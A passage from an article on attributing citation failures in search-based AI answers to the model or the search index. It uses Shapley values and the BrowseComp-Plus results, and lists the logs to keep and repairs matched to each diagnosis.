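Replacing both parts lowers the rate by 35 points, from 40% to 5%. How much of this each part gets depends on which one the tester replaces first. If the model goes first, it removes 30 points and the index removes the other 5. If the index goes first, it removes 25 and the model removes 10. The Shapley value averages the two orders:

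model = ½ × (30 + 10) = 20 points

index = ½ × (5 + 25) = 15 points

But these shares are not what each repair would achieve alone. A new model alone removes 30 of the 35 points, or 86%, and a new index alone removes 25, or 71%. Together the separate gains come to 55 points, 20 more than the two repairs achieve in combination. This overlap is the interaction:

40 − 10 − 15 + 5 = 20 points

Imagine that the test has 100 questions, that neither replacement causes new failures and that no failure needs both repairs. Then the 40 failures divide as follows:

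| What would prevent the failure | Failures |
|---|---|
| Only the new model | 10 |
| Only the new index | 5 |
| Either one | 20 |
| Neither | 5 |

The Shapley value divides the 20 shared failures equally, which gives the model 10 + 10 = 20 and the index 5 + 10 = 15. This split favors neither part, but it doesn't show that each part caused half of the shared failures, because every one of them required both the old model and the old index. With the four rates alone, the tester can't rule out failures that need both repairs, so the tester should also compare the results question by question.

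A small test can't show which share is larger. The two shares differ by 5 points, the same as the difference between the 15% and 10% in the table. With 100 separate questions for each combination, the margin of error on that difference is about 9 points either way. Using the same questions in all four combinations usually reduces this margin.

### Why the split depends on the replacements

*BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment of this form, although it counts correct answers instead of harmful citations. The researchers gave several models 830 difficult questions and a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. Each model searched the collection with BM25, which matches words, and with Qwen3-Embed-8B, which compares meanings. They used a fixed collection because live search services change constantly and don't let a tester isolate the search component.

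| Model | Correct with BM25 | Correct with Qwen3-Embed-8B |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 35.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14.3% | 36.8% |
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 70.1% |

An auditor could blame the same errors mostly on the model or almost entirely on the search program, depending on which replacement model they try. If the original product is GPT-4.1 with BM25 and the replacement model is GPT-5, accuracy rises by 55.5 points, of which the Shapley value attributes 38.0 to the model and 17.5 to the search program. If the replacement is Claude Sonnet 4, accuracy rises by 22.2 points, of which it attributes only 0.5 to the model.

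A Shapley share therefore measures how much better the chosen replacement is, and the auditor has to justify the choice. A reasonable replacement is a model or index that the company could have bought at a similar price, rather than a perfect index that no one sells, which would make almost any index look bad. In a dispute, each side has a reason to propose a replacement that makes the other's product look worse, so they should agree on the replacements before running the test.

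The gains also overlap here, by 6.6 points when GPT-5 is the replacement. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) describes a similar overlap within the search, where two components that do the same job help less together than the sum of their separate gains.

The same experiment shows how easily an auditor could blame the index for a model's poor searching. When both models searched the same documents with the same search program, BM25, GPT-4.1 found 16.4% of the documents that contained the evidence and GPT-5 found 61.7%. GPT-5 searched about 23 times per question, while GPT-4.1 searched about 10 times. A model that searched better could therefore have found most of the evidence that GPT-4.1 missed.

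A tester can separate a model's searching from its reading by giving model B the pages that model A retrieved. Suppose A fails 40% of the time, while B fails 25% of the time on A's pages and 10% on its own. Better reading then accounts for 15 points of the improvement and better searching for the other 15, though here too the split can depend on the order of the changes. Huang recommends similar controls for comparing search strategies: using the same documents, scoring evidence-finding and answering separately, and counting the searches.

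To test the index alone, the tester keeps the same model and changes the search. *SAGE* (2026) tests one research agent with three search programs. But when a model searches repeatedly, its later queries depend on earlier results, so changing the search can also change those queries. Replaying a fixed list of queries through each index avoids this problem.

### Which records to keep

Nobody can trace a citation months later without a record of the run. The most useful records are usually split between companies.

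| Record | What it helps settle | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| The question and earlier conversation | Whether the model's query fitted the request | The app's operator |
| Every query, with its time | Whether the rewording brought in the bad page | The model company and the index operator |
| The retrieved set, in order | Whether a better page was available | The index operator has what it sent, and the model company has what it received |
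| The results after filtering | Whether a filter removed a good page | Whoever runs the filter |
| The page's text at the time | Whether the page supported the sentence | The index operator if it stored a copy, the site's owner, or sometimes a public archive |
| The model version, instructions and settings | Whether a rerun tests the same system | The model company, and the app's developer for its own instructions |
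| The index version and any safety warnings | Whether the ranking has changed and whether the operator knew about the page | The index operator |

Pothuru and colleagues used a log of the query and evidence for each search, along with the final answer, which let them restart an agent from any point. Their documents didn't change between runs, but live web pages do, so a list of addresses isn't enough to recover what an agent read. Seo and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to fetch cited pages later.

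When two companies are involved, their records of the same search are worth comparing. If the index operator sent the organizer's ticket page and the model never received it, something between them removed it.

Keeping the full text of every page for every answer would be expensive, and the conversations contain private information. A company could keep complete records for a few weeks, and keep those for reported answers longer.

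### Matching the repair to the diagnosis

| Diagnosis | Repair | Who can make it |
|---|---|---|
| The model invented or remembered a dead address | Check links before showing the answer | The model company or app developer |
| The index returned a page that no longer exists | Revisit stored pages more often, and check links as well | The index operator, and the app developer for the link check |
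| The model misread the page or misplaced the link | Compare each sentence with the cited page, and train the model on these errors | The model company |
| The model's query brought in the bad page | Train the model to write better queries, or also search for the user's own words | The model company |
| The index holds a malicious page | Remove it or attach a warning that reaches the model | The index operator |
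| The index ranks a good page too low | Change the ranking | The index operator |
| The index lacks a good page | Collect the page, if its publisher allows this | The index operator, sometimes with the publisher |
| The model had a good page and chose a bad one | Train it to judge sources, or filter the results first | The model company or app developer |
| No reliable page exists | Tell the user so | The model company |
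| The model gives unsafe answers from safe pages | Train it to refuse as reliably with documents as without them | The model company |

Some repairs that seem likely to improve a model's choice of sources do little. In an experiment that Huang reviews, labeling each passage with its source raised accuracy by 2.1 points on one set of questions and lowered it by 0.7 on another. After any repair, the company should therefore rerun the failed cases, along with some ordinary questions to check whether other answers have become worse.

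When either repair would work, the company can start with the faster one. The app's developer may be able to block the fake ticket shop the same day, while the index operator may need longer to find and remove the shop's copies. In the assumed swap test, replacing the index after the model removes only 5 more percentage points, but that halves the remaining rate from 10% to 5%. For links that steal card details, the second repair is probably worth making.
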